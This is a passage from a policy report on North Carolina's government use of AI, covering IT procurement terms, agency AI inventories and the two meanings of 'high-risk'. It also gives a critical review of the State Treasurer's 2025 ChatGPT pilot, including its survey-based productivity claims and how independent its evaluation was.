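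An agency can make these suggestions binding by writing them into its bid documents. NCDIT's *Invitation for Bid (IFB) and Request for Quote (RFQ) Form* is the state's model form for buying IT goods and related software and services. Under the form, an agency's special terms take precedence over NCDIT's standard terms, which take precedence over the vendor's offer. Any terms the vendor adds have no force unless the state agrees to them. The form's change history, which runs from 2017 to August 2026, lists no revision about AI, so the standard text may not cover points such as training on state data.

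NCDIT uses a generative AI app to summarize vendor agreements and flag clauses that the state should reject or modify, according to its *Improving Efficiency in Analyzing Vendor Agreements* (2025). The department's legal and business analysts also take part in the review. For purchasing offices that want their own AI tools, *Procurement Unlocked* (Hsieh and Briggs, 2026) recommends products with audit trails, strict data policies and government security certification.

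### Faster tenders and the quality of review

In a request for proposals, the state invites vendors to offer a solution and a price. NCDIT reported that in 2025 it cut the time needed to complete one from 256 days to 62, a reduction of 76%, or more than six months. According to Carolina Journal, officials gave lawmakers figures in February 2026 that showed an average cut of roughly four months. The two accounts may cover different purchases or periods, but neither explains the difference.

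NCDIT's *NC Operational Efficiency* (2025) says that under the old purchasing process, an understaffed central office could not keep up with purchases and spent a lot of staff time on vendors' contract terms. Officials have since moved legal review earlier, standardized templates and automated contract routing.

However, these figures measure the speed of IT purchasing in general, not the quality of AI review. Staff can finish a tender sooner because they have better templates or read the offers less closely. Neither figure shows whether anyone checked an AI product's error rate or the source of its training data.

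The North Carolina AI Leadership Council has doubts about that review. It found in the Roadmap that agencies rely on internal mechanisms to evaluate products and "may not have the knowledge to evaluate AI alternatives". It recommended expert help and central guidance by June 2027, with the guidance covering new AI products, AI features that vendors add to existing software, and whether to buy or build a tool. The council wants to avoid adding steps to the procurement process, which may be difficult because someone has to ask the additional questions and understand the answers. Its proposed internal marketplace of approved AI tools, due in December 2026, could help because each agency wouldn't have to repeat the same review.

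### What goes into the AI inventory

An agency's inventory lists its AI tools, who uses them and for what purposes. NCDIT also requires agencies to list the type of AI. Agencies report their inventories to NCDIT and must update them at least once a year, but NCDIT's inventory page gives no common reporting date.

The sample entry below is for the chatbot that the Division of Employment Security launched in 2025. It is based on the Roadmap's one-sentence description, and "not stated" marks details missing from that sentence. The division would know these details, and some may be public elsewhere. The last five fields go beyond the basic inventory rule, but residents and reviewers would find them useful.

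| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Agency | Division of Employment Security, N.C. Department of Commerce |
| Tool | AI chatbot; product name and vendor not stated |
| Type of AI | Not stated |
| Users | Residents claiming unemployment benefits; any staff users not stated |
| Purpose | Help residents submit claims |
| In use since | 2025 |
| Personal data collected | Not stated |
| Role in decisions on claims | Not stated |
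| Risk level and date of last assessment | Not stated |
| Contact for errors and complaints | Not stated |

The entry does not give the type of AI, which matters because a generative chatbot can make up a filing deadline, while a chatbot that selects from answers written by staff can give a claimant the wrong answer but cannot invent one. The entry would also be more useful if it stated whether the chatbot only explains the form or passes information into the claim, because in the second case a mistake could reach the person who decides the claim.

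### Two meanings of "high-risk"

NCDIT and the governor mean different things by "high-risk". In May 2026, NCDIT's inventory page linked to a list of AI applications that the department had identified as high-risk. This is probably the list in NCDIT's *Use of High-Risk Applications Policy* (2023), whose three entries are TikTok, WeChat and DeepSeek. Only DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that NCDIT added in February 2025, is mainly an AI product.

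Under the cybersecurity policy, NCDIT lists applications that pose an unacceptable risk to state data, for example because the vendor may take part in government surveillance or espionage. Employees may not use the listed applications on state devices, or on their own devices over the state network. The State CIO can approve exceptions in writing for law enforcement and other legitimate purposes.

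Under Executive Order 24, "high-risk" instead describes a use of AI that could seriously affect residents. The Accelerator must disclose such uses. An approved system that helps decide who receives benefits could be high-risk even if its cybersecurity were excellent. A resident who found only the list of three banned applications would learn nothing about such systems. The AI Impact Assessment has its own "high" rating, and it is unclear whether that rating would lead to public disclosure.

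In May 2026, NCDIT's page still described the disclosure as something the Accelerator "will" do. The council wants to go further by December 2026, with plain-language public dashboards where residents can give feedback. These would cover all high-risk uses and some others that affect residents' experience of state services. The reporting was only just falling due in early December, and it is unclear whether any of it was public by then. Without public reporting, a resident would have to ask an agency for its inventory. The News & Observer's request for records on AI tools suggests that this can take many months.

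### Inventories in other states

Maryland's public dashboard lists 75 uses of AI, sorted by department, and 52 AI systems, according to the North Carolina AI Leadership Council. Connecticut lists 31 systems on its open data portal. These totals do not show which state uses more AI, because some states publish every system in their inventory and others only the high-risk ones. A typical entry gives the system's name, its purpose, a description of the use and the agency responsible.

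Maryland's separate count of uses seems worth copying. An agency might use one chatbot both to draft job postings and to summarize benefit appeals. A list of systems would show only one product, even though summarizing appeals carries much more risk.

Public inventories can miss a lot of AI use, as New York's first one did. The state published it on December 30, 2025, listing 19 programs from 13 of its roughly 100 agencies. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* found that it left out several well-known systems, including facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010. The inventory listed nothing from the State Police, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI threat monitor. It also left out chatbots at seven or more county social services departments.

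Dru Rai, who directs New York's technology office, told a budget hearing that he would guess the list was "smaller than it should be". He did not know whether agencies had withheld entries over safety or privacy concerns, as the rules allow. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gave another explanation. Agencies had to report AI that directly affects the public, and she argued they could reasonably disagree about whether this includes a tool that ranks permit applications or flags cases for investigation. The technology office had not independently checked the entries. California had a similar problem, reporting no high-risk uses of AI despite public controversies over several programs.

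North Carolina's planned dashboards would also be selective, so agencies could face the same disagreements over which uses to publish. The state has one advantage, because the inventories agencies send to NCDIT are supposed to include internal tools as well as public ones. NCDIT could compare these inventories with the dashboards and ask an agency to explain an omission. That check would work only if the inventories were complete, and agencies may miss AI features added by software updates.

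## Judging a pilot: the State Treasurer's ChatGPT trial

The Department of State Treasurer tested OpenAI's ChatGPT in two of its divisions between March and June 2025. Researchers at North Carolina Central University (NCCU) evaluated the trial. In April 2026, the department extended AI tools to all its divisions. Employees who took part in the trial mostly liked ChatGPT and believed it saved them time. Their opinions are weaker evidence than they may seem for the department's later claim that productivity rose by up to 10%.

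### How the trial worked

State Treasurer Brad Briner and OpenAI announced the 12-week trial on March 27, 2025, in the N.C. Department of State Treasurer's *NC Department of State Treasurer and Open AI Announce AI Pilot*. Briner and OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, signed a non-binding memorandum, according to Carolina Public Press. Under the memorandum, the department would pay nothing for standard use of ChatGPT, OpenAI would receive no private information, and the department would write a final report. Government Technology's *N.C. State Treasurer Will Pilot ChatGPT to Improve Efficiency* reported that the partnership grew out of a personal connection between Briner and Chatterji. OpenAI trained the employees each week.

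The Unclaimed Property Division holds more than $1.4 billion in forgotten bank accounts, wages, deposits and similar assets until the owners claim them. The State and Local Government Finance Division monitors the finances of more than 1,100 local government units. Briner chose these divisions because they work mainly with public data. He told Carolina Public Press that he was deliberately avoiding the "big, thorny, complicated question" of how to use AI on private data. This made the trial safer, but its results are weak evidence of how AI would perform in the department's health and retirement plans.

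Carolina Journal reported that Briner wanted to use ChatGPT to analyze financial statements faster and more accurately, to summarize regulations and automate routine messages, and to spot inconsistencies in data. Employees also used it to find companies that might be holding unclaimed property. In slides from the Office of the State Treasurer, a user asks for the names and addresses of fast-food franchisees in North Carolina. ChatGPT responds with a question about whether the user wants the largest franchisee of each brand or all of them.

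### The evaluation and its results

*Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (N.C. Department of State Treasurer, 2025) covers 36 employees in groups of 19 and 17. Organizers invited everyone in the two divisions, hand-picked the first group to include a range of jobs, and then added interested staff on a rolling basis. The researchers collected 38 survey responses and interviewed some participants. They caution that the participants were not a representative sample of the department's employees.

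The trial's evaluators found that 85% of participants had a positive experience. Participants saved an estimated 15 to 30 minutes a day at first, and 30 to 60 minutes or more by the end. About 48% used ChatGPT occasionally, 37% built it into several daily workflows, 12% used it for specific repeatable tasks and 4% did not use it. This breakdown assumes that the percentages follow the ranking Carolina Journal reported.

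Participants also gave some dramatic examples:

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | What the researchers did not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare audits | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | Time spent looking for missed differences |
| Review one vendor audit request | 90 minutes | 30 to 40 minutes | Whether the shorter time includes checking |
| Identify 25 fast-food franchisees | Hours | Seconds | How many of the names were correct |

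Checking matters a great deal for the first task. One participant said the changes ChatGPT found between two documents were correct "but not always complete." An employee can quickly confirm a difference ChatGPT listed, but finding one it missed means reading both documents, which could take most of the 20 minutes. Participants also reported wrong facts and citations, inconsistent formatting, and weak results in coding, math-heavy work and tasks that require legal precision. The researchers did not count these errors.

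The number of survey responses is also a problem. The evaluation's timeline lists one survey for the first group and three for the second, so full participation would have produced 70 responses. With 38 responses from 36 people, many employees probably did not answer both an early survey and a late one. Estimated savings may have risen because people got better at using ChatGPT, or because those who found it most useful kept answering. The researchers also report that 37.5% of participants had never used ChatGPT before. That would be 13.5 people out of 36, so at least this figure must come from a smaller group, whose size they do not give.

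### What a 10% gain would mean

At the end of the trial, employees estimated savings of 30 to 60 minutes, or about 6% to 12.5% of an eight-hour day. Briner's figure of about 10%, or 48 minutes, is a plausible summary of those estimates. But he told reporters in August 2025 that productivity had improved by about 10% in the trial's "early phases," when employees were estimating savings of 15 to 30 minutes, or roughly 3% to 6%.

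By April 2026, Briner was describing the gain more cautiously, as "up to 10%" in "certain divisions," but he expected to repeat it across the entire staff, according to the N.C. Department of State Treasurer (2026). Government Technology's *North Carolina Treasurer Embraces Widespread Use of AI* reported that he also told The News & Observer that the department had measured how long routine tasks took and that NCCU had validated the result. The published evaluation describes surveys and interviews, but it does not describe timing tasks or report a 10% gain. The department may have other measurements that it has not released.

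Employees' estimates of the time they saved are a poor substitute for measured output, because employees have to remember or guess how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT. One participant admitted to not having recorded how long each task took before using AI. Employees may also remember how quickly a draft appeared but forget how long they spent correcting it.

Even an accurate estimate of the time saved would not show whether the department produced more, because saved time raises output only if employees use it for more work. If an employee saves 48 minutes and reviews no extra audits, the easier day is worth something, but the department produces no more than before. If that employee spent all 48 minutes on more of the same work, their output would rise by about 11%.

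### Pennsylvania's trial

NCCU's researchers modeled their approach on a larger trial in Pennsylvania. *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2025) reports that the state gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in 14 agencies over a year and collected 599 surveys from 136 of them. Participants estimated that they saved 95 minutes a day and spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT. It is unclear whether they had already subtracted the 35 minutes. If not, the net saving would be an hour a day.

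Pennsylvania's figures have the same basic weakness, since volunteers estimated both numbers in an exit survey and there was no comparison group. The state was more open about who might be missing, warning that its 4% figure for non-users was probably too low because people who stopped using ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. Participants had expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average but reported half as many.

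North Carolina's figures for positive experiences (85%), occasional users (48%) and non-users (4%) are the same as Pennsylvania's. NCCU's researchers also quote a pilot participant as saying that ChatGPT "made the final product more fitting for the target audience," the same words Pennsylvania had published four months earlier. The matching percentages could be a coincidence, but the most likely explanation seems to be that text from Pennsylvania's report, which served as a model for North Carolina's, stayed in by mistake. The department could clear this up by publishing the anonymized survey data.

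### Money identified and money returned

In June 2025 the N.C. Department of State Treasurer (2025) announced that the trial had found "millions of dollars in potential unclaimed property." Staff had used ChatGPT to identify companies that probably held such property, and the department estimated that the total "could" reach millions. Before anyone received a check, the company still had to confirm that it held the property and turn it over to the state, and then the owner had to claim it.

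Briner's statement in the July evaluation leaves out the word "potential." OpenAI's *A 12-week AI pilot for faster audits and more unclaimed property returned* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title but gives no amount returned.

The division's totals can change a lot without AI. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, before the trial, the division took in $331 million and paid a record $115.1 million on 145,032 claims, according to the N.C. Department of State Treasurer. The payout rose that year even though the number of claims fell by about 48,000. Receipts, claims paid and the amount paid all grew in 2025–26. In the department's *NC Cash Names MaryAnne Fitzpatrick as New Leader* (2026), Briner credited the growth to the division's retiring head and gave no figure for AI's contribution.

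At the launch, Briner planned to measure whether audit timelines improved and whether the department noticeably reduced the $1.4 billion, according to WFAE's *NC state government turns to ChatGPT* (2025). These were good measures, but the evaluation reports neither.

### How independent was the evaluation?

The N.C. Department of State Treasurer called the evaluation an "independent study" in *State Treasurer Briner* (2025). Six weeks earlier, it had announced that it would collaborate on the report with OpenAI and NCCU. The department holds the report's copyright, and the researchers thank it and OpenAI for their "leadership and partnership." NCCU also hosts OpenAI-led training academies.

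None of this shows that the researchers changed a result to please anyone, and they published complaints about accuracy. But "evaluation by a partner" would be a fairer description of their work. They conclude that the trial "proved a strong success," which is a stronger claim than survey answers from an unrepresentative group can support. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026) that politicians would not enjoy announcing that an AI pilot had been a mistake, which is a general reason to want more independent evaluation.

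### What a stronger trial would record

A better trial would give similar work to employees with and without ChatGPT and measure the results of both groups. In the finance division, organizers could randomly select half of 200 audit reviews to be done with ChatGPT and have the rest done without it. For unclaimed property, they could randomly divide a list of companies between an AI-assisted search and the usual one.

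| Measure | How the department could record it |
|---|---|
| Time per task | Log the time from opening a file to final approval, for both groups |
| Checking time | Log prompting, verification and corrections separately, and include them in the total |
| Error rate | Have a reviewer who does not know which files involved ChatGPT count wrong statements and omissions |
| Cost | Add licenses, training and IT support |
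| Money returned | Follow each company from first contact to property received and claims paid |

The last measure could take a year or more, because companies and owners need time to respond. The N.C. Department of State Treasurer already charts its annual results in *Unclaimed Property Division FY 2026 Accountability Metrics*, but it would need to mark which receipts came from companies that staff found with AI.

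The 2025 trial had no comparison group, but its employees started in two groups, and the second could have served as one while it waited for access. Organizers would have had to choose the first group at random and time everyone's work from the beginning, which would have cost little and delayed nobody's access.

### The 2026 extension

On April 13, 2026, the department announced that it had finished testing and was introducing AI in all its divisions. Route Fifty's *North Carolina Treasurer’s office expands use of AI throughout the agency* (2026) reports that the department was paying about $113,000 a year for three products: $51,700 for 150 ChatGPT licenses, $16,200 for Microsoft Copilot and $45,100 for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The new NC Investment Authority was also negotiating to buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

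The ChatGPT licenses cost about $345 each. If an hour of an employee's time costs the state $40 (an assumed figure), a license pays for itself once it saves about nine useful hours a year, or roughly two minutes per working day. So the purchase could be sensible even if the actual time savings are far below 10%. Undetected errors are a bigger concern than the license fee, since one bad audit review could cost much more than $345.

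The department listed coding, audit comparisons and legal compliance among its uses of AI. Participants in 2025 had reported problems with all three. Those problems may have shrunk, because AI models improved considerably over the following year and the department tested several products. But its announcement gave no results from the later tests.

The department said it has a strict AI policy to protect personal and private data, and that its IT team will track how staff use AI and how well it works. Eric Naisbitt, the office's head of staff, told Elon News Network (2026) that employees must complete ethics training before they get access. Briner said that the contracts bar the AI companies from training their models on the state's data, and that staff who handle sensitive health and retirement data will use AI less.

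Briner defends the extension by saying the department has a "moral obligation to the taxpayer" to spend money wisely, which includes working more efficiently. The State Employees Association of North Carolina replied that it did not oppose progress but that AI's effect on workers was "a great unknown." Its executive director, Ardis Watkins, asked the department to be open with employees about its AI tools, involve them in the process and commit to protecting the workforce. She also wanted the public to know more about how the office would use AI.

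Briner has said that AI is not about replacing public servants, and that layoffs are "not in the narrative right now." This describes his present plans but does not commit him to them. Taxpayers can gain from higher productivity mainly if the same staff do more or if fewer staff do the same work. Briner appears to favor the first, and told OpenAI that AI would probably make employees busier. They may not welcome that. Briner said that about half the staff were "essentially not willing" to use AI when the trial began.

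Pennsylvania has done more to reassure its employees. Governor Josh Shapiro wrote to them that the aim was not to replace workers with AI. The state also signed an agreement with SEIU Local 668, a union representing 10,000 state workers, that requires people to oversee and review AI output. The union's president, Steve Catanese, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the protections were not guaranteed forever. Briner could still make a similar written commitment.

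### How the trial compares with the Framework

The Treasurer's department has a statutory exemption, so the Framework may not have bound it. But Briner has said the department is "not just following state policy, but exceeding state policy," so it is reasonable to compare its public record with what NCDIT asks of agencies.

| Step in the Framework | What the department or NCCU has made public | What their announcements and evaluation do not describe |
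|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Participants reviewed and refined ChatGPT's output | Who had to check which work |
| Notice to affected people | Press releases about the trial and the extension | Notices to the companies or local governments concerned |
| Testing and NIST risk assessment | The 2025 trial, followed by tests of other products | A NIST assessment or error rates |
| Privacy | The limit to public data; the later contract terms | A Privacy Threshold Analysis |
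| Training | OpenAI's sessions in 2025; training for all divisions in 2026 | How the department tests what staff learned |
| Monitoring and audit | The evaluation; a plan to track use and effectiveness | Results of the tracking |
| AI inventory | Product names, costs and some uses | An inventory entry reported to NCDIT |

The gaps in the last column are not evidence that the department skipped a step, because agencies send their privacy forms and inventories to NCDIT, which does not require them to publish either one. The AI records that the department gave The News & Observer may also cover some of the gaps. NCDIT issued its scored AI Impact Assessment after the 2025 trial but before the department bought its ChatGPT licenses in March 2026. A completed assessment would be the most useful document for the department to release next, because it should include the error rates that the evaluation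 lacks.
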